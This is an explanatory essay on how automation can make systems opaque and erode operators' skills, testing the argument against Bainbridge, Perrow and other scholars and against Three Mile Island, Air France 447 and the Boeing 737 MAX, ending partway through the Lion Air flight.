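# Opacity and the loss of human intuition as sources of risk in highly automated systems

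## The argument that automation outruns human understanding

Automation is the use of machines to do control, planning or decision-making work that people used to do. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, a trading program buys and sells shares, and protective devices disconnect a power line that carries too much current. Pilots, traders and grid controllers still watch the machines, and their employers expect them to step in when something goes wrong. Researchers use the term "socio-technical system" for the machines, the people who run them, and the organisations and rules around both.

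Since the early 1980s, psychologists, sociologists and engineers have argued that as machines do more of the work of running a system, the people in charge lose track of what it is doing and lose the practice they would need to take over. The system then becomes fragile, meaning that a small disturbance tends to cause a disproportionately large failure. The argument has five steps, any of which could be false while the others are true.

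1. Automation makes a system harder to follow for the people responsible for it.
2. People who stop doing the work lose their skill and their intuition.
3. Situations that the designers did not foresee still occur, and still need people.
4. People then notice the trouble late and act badly.
5. Where coupling is tight, so that the system has no slack, the failure spreads.

A system is opaque to a group of people when they cannot follow how it works, so the same system can be opaque to one group and not to another. Intuition here means the fast, practised recognition of what a system is doing and what to do next, which people build through experience with feedback.

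Even if all five steps hold, automation may still make a system safer. In an invented example, a plant under manual control has 100 emergencies a year, and its operators mishandle one in a hundred, which gives one serious failure a year. Automation then prevents 95 of the emergencies, but the operators are now out of practice and mishandle one in ten of the five that remain. The plant has half as many serious failures, even though its operators are ten times as likely to mishandle an emergency. Automation has increased the total damage only if each failure now does more than twice as much damage as before, which is why the step about spreading matters so much.

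### Bainbridge: the work left over

The steps about lost skill and late action draw most on *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to get rid of them. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operators the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Mostly they must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

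Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic control may perform like a beginner again. He also takes over when something is already wrong with the plant, and he will have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

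Knowledge decays too. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they forget classroom teaching without practice. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who must act on an alarm at once has no time to do this.

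Monitoring an automated system is as hard as controlling it. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A worse problem is that when a company installs a computer because it weighs more variables faster than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to correct. Bainbridge's account thus gives a mechanism for opacity, the first step in the argument, as well as for the later steps.

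Her paper relies on other people's experiments, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Decades of research supported her point about the limits of vigilance. For the claim that later generations of operators would lack the skills of the former manual operators who monitored the first automated plants, she cited "some concern". A few of the results she included go against her argument. In one cockpit-simulator study, manual control was better for a single loop, but overall control in the complex cockpit environment was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal weather and similar conditions but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think.

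Bainbridge proposed keeping operators in practice rather than automating less. She suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practise on simulators. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

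### Perrow and Three Mile Island

Bainbridge writes about the operator of a single plant and says little about how trouble spreads between its parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow addressed that question in *Normal Accidents* (1984), where he sorted hazardous technologies along two dimensions. He later summarised these in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*.

One dimension is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. An assembly line has little, because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end. A chemical plant has more, since it may use the waste heat of one stage to warm another. Complexity grows with feedback loops, components that serve several functions, and instruments that give only indirect information. The other dimension is tight coupling, in which the parts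 have no slack between them, so a change in one reaches others before anyone can step in.

Complexity and tight coupling do not always occur together. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and when it fails everyone can understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow was concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works. In these systems, several small failures can interact in a way that nobody foresaw and bring down part or all of the system. He called this a system accident, or a normal accident. He used "normal" to mean that such accidents are inherent in the system's design, though he thought they were rare.

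His example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where one of two reactors partly melted on 28 March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence of events. At about four in the morning, the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam while instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was shut.

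The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core. The vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one. They judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the circuit, where the water was high. When the coolant pumps began to vibrate, the operators turned them off. They also cut back the emergency cooling water because they feared filling the pressurizer completely. The water in the vessel dropped, and the core overheated.

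Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of these failures on its own. By his account, they followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted before a newcomer saw what was happening about two hours in. The harm outside the plant was slight. The Commission estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about one millirem, compared with six for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable effects on health.

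The accident fits most of the five steps. The operators could not see the state of the core and acted badly, the designers had not foreseen the combination, and one failure led to the next. But neither account suggests that automation had eroded the operators' skill. They applied their training faithfully to a situation it did not cover. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence about missing instruments and poor preparation, but it provides almost no evidence about step 2.

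Perrow and the presidential commission that investigated the accident also disagreed about what made it inevitable. The commission's conclusion, printed in Physics Today, was that an accident like this one "was eventually inevitable" given bad training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. An industry can fix all of those, and the Regulatory Commission lists revised operator training and better instruments among the changes that followed. Perrow made the stronger claim that even a company that tried hard would eventually have had an accident.

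Scholars of high-reliability organisations oppose that stronger claim. These organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Critics also dispute whether anyone can test the claim. Perrow himself applied it sparingly. He attributed the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters to large, avoidable mistakes, and classed none of them as a true system accident.

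Perrow's two dimensions, complexity and coupling, describe how engineers and managers arrange a system, whether people or machines run it. New technology can move a system in either direction along them. The parts of a jet engine interact more simply than those of a piston engine, and air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology made separation rules and narrow routes possible. But a new safeguard is also one more part that can fail. Perrow also saw a dilemma for whoever is in command. Tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the centre, while complexity calls for freedom to act on the spot, where people can recognise an unusual interaction. He knew of no clear way to have both without a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

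### Rochlin: one thesis for cockpits, markets and control rooms

Gene Rochlin, a professor of energy and resources at the University of California, had studied operations on aircraft carriers. In *Trapped in the Net*, Rochlin (1997) connected computer trading, the work of expert operators and smart weapons. He thought that in all three areas computers were coming between skilled workers and the thing they worked on, and computer networks were reducing the time anyone had to correct a mistake.

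Rochlin borrowed the phrase "having the bubble" for the state in which a controller or pilot has everything relevant to the task in mind at once. Publishers Weekly's review of *Trapped in the Net* highlighted his claim that operators of computerised nuclear plants are less likely to have an intuitive feel for things going wrong. He coined the term "slack consumption" for the loss of spare time. According to Salon (1997), he conceded that this might not matter much in ordinary e-mail. He worried about an air traffic control centre in a thunderstorm, or a warship under fire. He thought markets fitted the pattern too. Traders had learned their craft by apprenticeship, and the old markets took hours or days to react to a trend that a networked market can follow almost at once.

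The computer scientist Peter Ladkin reviewed the book in detail and was not persuaded that these cases belong together. He found no definition, in Rochlin or anywhere else, of what it means for automation to "distance" a worker from the task. Some automation seems to do the reverse. On a traditional aircraft, the thrust lever sets a level of thrust, and the pilot must readjust it during a descent to hold the right speed. On the Airbus A320, the lever can set the speed in certain modes, and the engines adjust to keep it. Since the pilot usually wants a particular speed, this automation arguably brings the pilot closer to the goal.

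Ladkin's other complaint, which is more damaging, is that an automated aircraft has a pilot at the centre who receives the results and can overrule the machine, while an automated market has nobody in that position. The first four steps all concern a person who is supposed to understand and intervene, so applying them to a market requires identifying that person, whether as a trader at one firm, the exchange, or a regulator. Rochlin's thesis can cover both cockpits and trading floors partly because it leaves that person unspecified.

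### Opaque to whom

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine-learning programs. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides how its system works. The second is lack of expertise, when anyone may inspect the code but few can read it. The third is scale and complexity, when even specialists with full access cannot follow how the program gets from its data to its result. These problems need different remedies. Publishing the code ends secrecy but does not help people who cannot read it, and teaching them to read code does not help when even the program's own engineers cannot understand how it works.

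Three Mile Island does not fit neatly into any of Burrell's categories. The plant had no instrument to measure the water level in the reactor vessel, but nobody was hiding the level, and the engineers could understand the physics. Burrell was writing about software, but a physical plant can also be opaque because nobody measured an important quantity.

Passenger lifts are hard to reconcile with the view that opacity is dangerous in itself. People ride them safely all day, though hardly any passenger could explain how the controller decides which floor to serve next, or what would hold the car if a cable broke. Lifts are also safe even though attendants no longer drive them by hand and that skill has nearly vanished.

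Lift passengers are safe because nobody expects them to do anything. When a lift detects a fault it stops, which is mostly a nuisance, and a mechanic who does understand it has time to inspect it. This follows Bainbridge's rule that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. She saw that problems start with processes that somebody or something must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. If the process can wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, as it may in a pressurised-water reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the plant.

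Step 1 therefore has to be about the people whose job is to intervene in a system that cannot simply stop. Opacity to passengers, customers or the public may be objectionable for other reasons, but it does not start the chain of events the argument describes.

### Whether the lost intuition was any good

Step 2 needs a similar restriction, because losing an intuition does harm only if the intuition was sound, and much expert intuition is not. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when expert intuition can be trusted. The two agreed on more than they had expected, although Klein had spent his career admiring experts such as fire commanders and Kahneman had spent his showing that experts are often wrong.

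Both accepted a definition by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, for whom intuition "is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. Chess masters remember an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Fire commanders usually think of a single course of action, imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work, and then act. Nurses in one neonatal unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first could not explain how.

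Recognition of this kind requires surroundings with regular cues, so that the same signs tend to come before the same events, and long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants meet both conditions. The future price of a single share does not meet the first, because the current price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would get typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands. His hunches kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

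People cannot tell by introspection which sort of intuition they have, and their confidence is a poor guide. An operator's or trader's sense of having lost their feel for the system or market is therefore weak evidence that they have lost it.

Applied to automation, this divides Rochlin's cases. A plant operator who made adjustments by hand and saw the result within minutes had an intuition worth keeping, but a program that replaces a stock picker's hunches takes nothing of value from the system. A trader may have had a sound feel for something narrower, such as whether orders were arriving in the usual way, since Kahneman and Klein think it normal for professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others. They also report a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63,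 the people did better in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. Machines also have an advantage in very predictable settings, like the automatic trains at airports, where people have little to add and their attention occasionally lapses.

One difficulty with step 2 remains. The emergencies that matter are the ones nobody foresaw, and nobody gets practice with rapid feedback in those, even without automation. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding, a situation outside all their experience. Operators who ran systems manually may not have handled a crisis that was new to them any better. Klein would answer that real experts at least recognise when a situation is abnormal and start to think. That is plausible, but the value of routine practice then depends on how well it carries over to unfamiliar events,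 which needs to be measured.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct test of opacity is to interrupt operators during a task, with and without automation, and ask what the system is doing and what it will do next. Frequent automation surprises among well-trained staff, in which a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot explain, would also support this step of the argument. Evidence that better displays let operators know more about their plant than their manual predecessors did would count against it, while the number of computers in the system is not evidence either way.

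Tests of skill loss have to compare people who still practise with people who do not, and measure manual skills separately from thinking skills, because the two may decay at different rates. Inside Science reported on a study of airline pilots, led by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, that separated working the controls from tasks such as troubleshooting. Step 2 would be doubtful if skills lasted for years without use, or came back after an hour in a simulator.

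Whether unforeseen situations still need people is partly a question of how often the automation cannot continue or a person has to do something that no procedure covers. These occasions are hard to count because an emergency that the staff handle quietly leaves little trace, while a disaster gets an inquiry. Perrow similarly complained that investigators blame the conditions they find at the scene of an accident, but nobody looks at the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. A system that can always stop safely, like the lift, is a counterexample to step 3 no matter how often it breaks down.

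People also noticed problems late and responded badly before there was any automation, so a case of human error in an automated system shows little without a comparison. Ladkin compared two incidents. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with some of the most advanced electronics in the navy, shot down an Iranian airliner whose crew had done nothing hostile, even though the ship's own systems were supplying evidence against the decision. Five years earlier a Soviet fighter, with little more than radar and radio to guide it, had shot down a Korean airliner after a rushed identification. In both cases people under pressure fixed on a first impression and discounted what did not fit. Rochlin blamed the way the technology on the Vincennes was arranged, while Ladkin thought the technology had made little difference. Two incidents are too few to settle the disagreement, but Ladkin's is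 the right kind of comparison, because step 4 requires evidence that people in automated systems do worse than people facing similar trouble without automation.

In the last step, investigators have to trace how a failure spread, how fast, and whether anyone had time to cut the connection. They also have to rule out common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share a design, a program or a supplier. This can look like spreading even though nothing has passed between the units. The turn of the year 2000 tested both, because computers all over the world had the same defect in handling dates. Perrow took the result partly as evidence against his own view. Many systems failed, including cash machines and power plants, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He gave some of the credit to repairs made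 beforehand and to the fact that everyone was watching.

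## Air France 447: pilots who could not read their aircraft

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Both engines were running, and the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs. Ice had disrupted the speed readings, at first for only 29 seconds on the left-hand display. Within a minute the pilots had stalled the aircraft, and they never recognised the stall.

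Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck and its flight recorders, at a depth of 3,900 metres. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, used the recordings to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### From cruise to impact

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air. Each probe has a heater and feeds a separate system. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter the tubes faster than the heaters can clear them, and the measured speed drops sharply for a minute or two. Having three probes protects well against a fault in one of them, but poorly against a common-mode failure such as ice blocking all three at once.

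At 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The 32-year-old copilot in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, was the pilot flying. The 37-year-old copilot on the left, who had 6,547 hours, was monitoring. They expected turbulence, and at about 2:08 they turned slightly left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed soon after by the automatic thrust control. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying said he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved his stick to the left and back. The nose soon rose to 11 degrees up, compared with about 2.5 in cruise, and the aircraft began to climb. A stall warning sounded briefly twice. At 2:10:16 his colleague said they had lost the speeds, then asked him several times to descend. The pilot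 flying lowered the nose, but only to about 6 degrees up, and the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The smooth flow over the wing breaks up, the wing loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to get it back. At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning started again and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

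When the captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, the aircraft was passing 35,000 feet and descending at about 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still up and its angle of attack above 40 degrees. At 2:13:32 the pilot flying remarked that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, three minutes and 37 seconds after the long stall warning began.

The BEA also simulated what would have happened if the pilot flying had left his stick alone when the autopilot disconnected. In the simulation, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The turbulence was light and did not cause the climb.

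### What the pilots could not see

On a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the A330, the sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, which usually applies, the computers limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Between 2:10:00 and 2:10:10, the speed readings fell suddenly and the computers responded by switching to alternate law. The stick still controlled pitch in much the same way, but without the stall protection, holding it back could now stall the aircraft.

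The human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this kind of problem in the 1990s by questioning airline pilots and watching them fly simulators. They described "automation surprises", which commonly resulted from mode confusion. A pilot would believe a system was in one mode when it was in another, so a familiar action had an unexpected result. Experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the modes, especially for rare situations, and some modes changed without a command from the pilot.

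The autopilot's disconnection was clearly an automation surprise. Mode confusion is harder to establish, because the monitoring pilot mentioned alternate law aloud about 11 seconds into the emergency. The pilot flying pulled back, as someone who still trusted the protections of normal law might well have done, but flight recorders cannot show what he believed.

The monitoring pilot saw that the aircraft was climbing, but he could not easily tell that the pilot flying was pulling back on his stick. In many airliners the two control columns move together, so each pilot can feel the other's inputs. The A330's sidesticks are not linked, and each sits on the outer side of its pilot, where the other pilot cannot readily see it. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once. Neither announced the second change, and about two minutes later both were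 moving their sticks at the same time.

The flight directors, crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to steer to follow a chosen path, were another source of trouble. They disappear when the computers lack two valid sources of speed data and return automatically when the data agree again, which happened several times on this flight. For ten seconds from 2:10:26 they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and for most of the following minute, including most of the long stall warning, for 1,400 feet a minute. The procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to switch them off, but they never did. It is uncertain whether the pilot flying followed the bars, but following them while the aircraft was falling would presumably have kept the nose up.

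The stall warning depended on the speed readings in two ways. Its threshold varies with speed, and the false low readings raised that threshold, which probably cut short the first two warnings. The warning also stops when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the computers then treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. This cutoff is meant to prevent false alarms, since the sensors need enough airflow to work. But soon after 2:11:42 the aircraft was so deeply stalled that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped.

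About half a minute later the pilot flying pushed the stick forward, which was the right thing to do. The speeds became valid again, and the warning came back. This reversal, which many accounts of the accident stress, explains only part of what happened. The warning came back ten times in all, twice with a pull on the stick rather than a push. It had also sounded for 54 seconds before it first fell silent, and the pilot flying had pulled back the whole time.

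The A330 did not display the angle of attack, so its pilots had to infer it from other readings. Three Mile Island similarly had no gauge for the water around the core. The A330's central warning screen had room for seven lines and listed systems that had dropped out, but it gave no general message explaining why. The monitoring pilot read the items out in a disorganised way. Research cited by the BEA suggests that people under a heavy workload may fail to take in an alarm that conflicts with what they see.

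All this is good evidence for step 1, though the pilots had no trouble following the aircraft until the automation disconnected, which is when Bainbridge had predicted that operators would be least prepared. Even then, the aircraft was only partly opaque to them. The altimeter was working, as the remark about 10,000 feet shows, and all three speed displays agreed for a while from about 2:11:06.

The crash supports step 5 much less. The aircraft's systems were tightly coupled, since the loss of speed data removed the autopilot, automatic thrust control and stall protection within seconds. But the failure did not spread beyond the aircraft. One crash also cannot show whether fly-by-wire aircraft are more dangerous than older ones, which would require comparing accident rates.

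### Which flying skills fade

The pilot flying had spent 61 hours in the air in the previous 30 days, but had made only two take-offs and one landing. Long-haul pilots fly by hand mainly near the ground, and an aircraft behaves differently at high altitude. One extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a speed loss of about 5 knots during take-off or approach, but 25 knots in cruise, where only about a degree and a half separates normal flight from the stall warning.

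The best-known experiment on whether automation erodes pilots' skills suggests that handling is the more durable part of those skills, so automation may not have eroded his handling. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

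The pilots first flew set routes on autopilot, by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle, and by hand from the basic instruments. The experimenters counted a deviation of more than 10 knots from the assigned speed as a speed error. During the arrival, pilots made speed errors on 4 of 48 assignments with the autopilot, 11 with the flight director and 7 from basic instruments, differences that were not statistically significant. During a missed approach, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, the difference was significant, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The table lists 2 speed errors in 32 with the flight director and 12 in 32 without it, but according to the text, errors were more likely with the flight director. Casner's team judged that the pilots' hand-eye skills were rusty but largely intact, and recommended some extra practice at flying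 from basic instruments.

The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. The experimenters took away the flight management computer, which tracks the route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged when to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

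Finally, the experimenters secretly disabled the automatic failure warnings and introduced three instrument failures. In the third, they made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| Failure | Pilots who noticed a problem | Cross-checked instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
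| False airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The case in the last row is the closest to Air France 447. Almost all the pilots worked out that the airspeed reading was false, yet almost all still flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, which shakes the control column on this aircraft. Half of them triggered it at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. But 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the pilot of the Air France flight.

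Every two minutes or so, the experimenters also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent when they flew by hand from basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their thinking skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing, but lose them if they don't.

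That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. There were only 16 pilots, all volunteers, and nobody had measured their skills earlier in their careers. Inattentive people may simply do worse at both tasks. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airline did no better than the rest, which is some evidence against a simple theory of disuse. Casner's team thought the practice might cover only a few familiar failures.

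Casner's team recounts an older experiment that gives firmer evidence about forgetting. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, then retested them after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had deteriorated considerably. Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly, while a computer handles much of the mental work.

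Step 2 therefore needs to be split in two. The evidence that automation erodes handling skills is weak, at least for pilots who first learned them well, but there is better evidence that it erodes navigation and diagnosis. The crew of Air France 447 failed mainly at diagnosis, but no one knows how well the same pilots would have diagnosed the problem ten years earlier.

The pilots' training may also have given them bad intuitions. The BEA found that pilots learn to treat flying too fast as a grave danger, partly because some older aircraft could become uncontrollable at high speed. On a modern wing, drag rises so steeply with speed that dangerous speeds are very hard to reach. A pilot who feared overspeed would raise the nose, and at about the time the long stall warning began, the right-hand display may have indicated that the aircraft was accelerating.

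### Why other crews survived

The BEA's human-factors group asked whether another crew would have acted the same way. It could draw on the BEA's study of 13 other flights in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable speed readings in the cruise. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law. Every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, although nine flights had stall warnings and one had invalid speed readings for three minutes and 20 seconds without a break, far longer than the first failure on the Air France flight.

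These crews had not understood the situation much better. Four of them failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any had applied the procedure, which called for a steady pitch of 5 degrees at that altitude. In statements from a slightly larger group of 17 events, crews said they had difficulty making sense of the warnings, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the rest. They survived because they kept the pitch roughly constant or descended.

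In another case, on a TAM A330 flight in November 2003, both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees. They pushed forward hard whenever the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

These flights strengthen the case for step 1, since crew after crew found the aircraft hard to read, but they weaken step 4 as a general rule, because most of these pilots did little harm. The mistake is not limited to automated aircraft. In December 1974, near New York, ice blocked the speed probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727, which had conventional controls. Its crew also raised the nose and stalled, and all three people on board died.

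Part of what was different about the Air France crew was their training. In the 2008–2009 season each copilot had done one simulator exercise with unreliable airspeed, and neither had done one in his original A320 course. Their recorded stall exercises covered the stall warning and how to recognise an approaching stall, and the airline's stall procedure dated from 1999. If the pilots had never learned to recover an airliner from a full stall at altitude, they cannot have lost that skill through automation. However, the pilot flying had held a glider licence since 2001, and glider pilots learn early to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

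Coordination between the pilots also failed. The captain was absent for the first minute and a half, and the less experienced copilot was both flying and acting as the captain's relief. The monitoring pilot correctly told his colleague to descend but did not make sure he did it. Linked controls might have helped the monitoring pilot, although clear announcements would have helped on any aircraft. Fatigue may have played a part, but the BEA heard no signs of it on the recording and could not find out how the crew had slept in Rio.

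### The conviction of Airbus and Air France

The criminal case took almost 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, a higher chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found some imprudent errors but no indisputable causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum.

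The court's list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), mostly concerns what the companies knew and failed to pass on. The court found that Airbus had kept rating the failure of the speed probes "major", when a "dangerous" rating would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft, and had been slow to warn the airlines. Airbus should also have added a message to the warning screen explaining the origin of the failure and introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. Experts had told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made too little use of their reports of similar icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

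The judges held that each fault had indirectly but certainly contributed to the deaths, and they rejected the defence that pilot error alone had caused the crash. France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) quotes them as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes further than the BEA, which does not assign blame and lists the pilots' inputs and failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash.

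On the day of the ruling, Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. In its statement, *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus also pointed out that public prosecutors had argued against a conviction. Air France said it would appeal too.

The court's findings matter most for step 3, which is about situations that designers did not foresee. The manufacturer and the airline both had reports of ice in the speed probes before the accident. The automation still could not handle it and returned control to the pilots, so the case does show that people remain necessary. But it is poor evidence that designers will always fail to foresee some situations, because this problem was already known, and better probes, a clearer message and a few hours in a simulator could have dealt with it.

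## Boeing 737 MAX: automation the pilots had not been told about

Unlike the Air France pilots, whose manuals described their aircraft's control laws, most Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not know that their aircraft had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the nose down without any command from them. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two nearly new aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

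### A small correction that grew

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing instead put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the engines had to go further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. The nose tended to rise further, and in a tight turn that regulators require as a test, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken. American rules call for a smooth transition. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not work well enough, so it turned to software.

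MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail that pilots also adjust, or trim, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose if the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they had trimmed, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. With a sensor stuck on a high reading, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

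Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Birds and ground equipment can hit the sensors. The House Committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

The first version of MCAS could do little harm because it responded only to a high angle of attack combined with a high G-force, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left the official rating unchanged.

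Boeing's engineers did ask about faulty sensor data. In December 2015 one asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety matter. Participants at a meeting on 22 June concluded that no redesign was needed.

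Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version took data from two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power over it. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air MAX. The sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and nobody noticed. When the aircraft took off for Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on for the rest of the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated several more times before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself.

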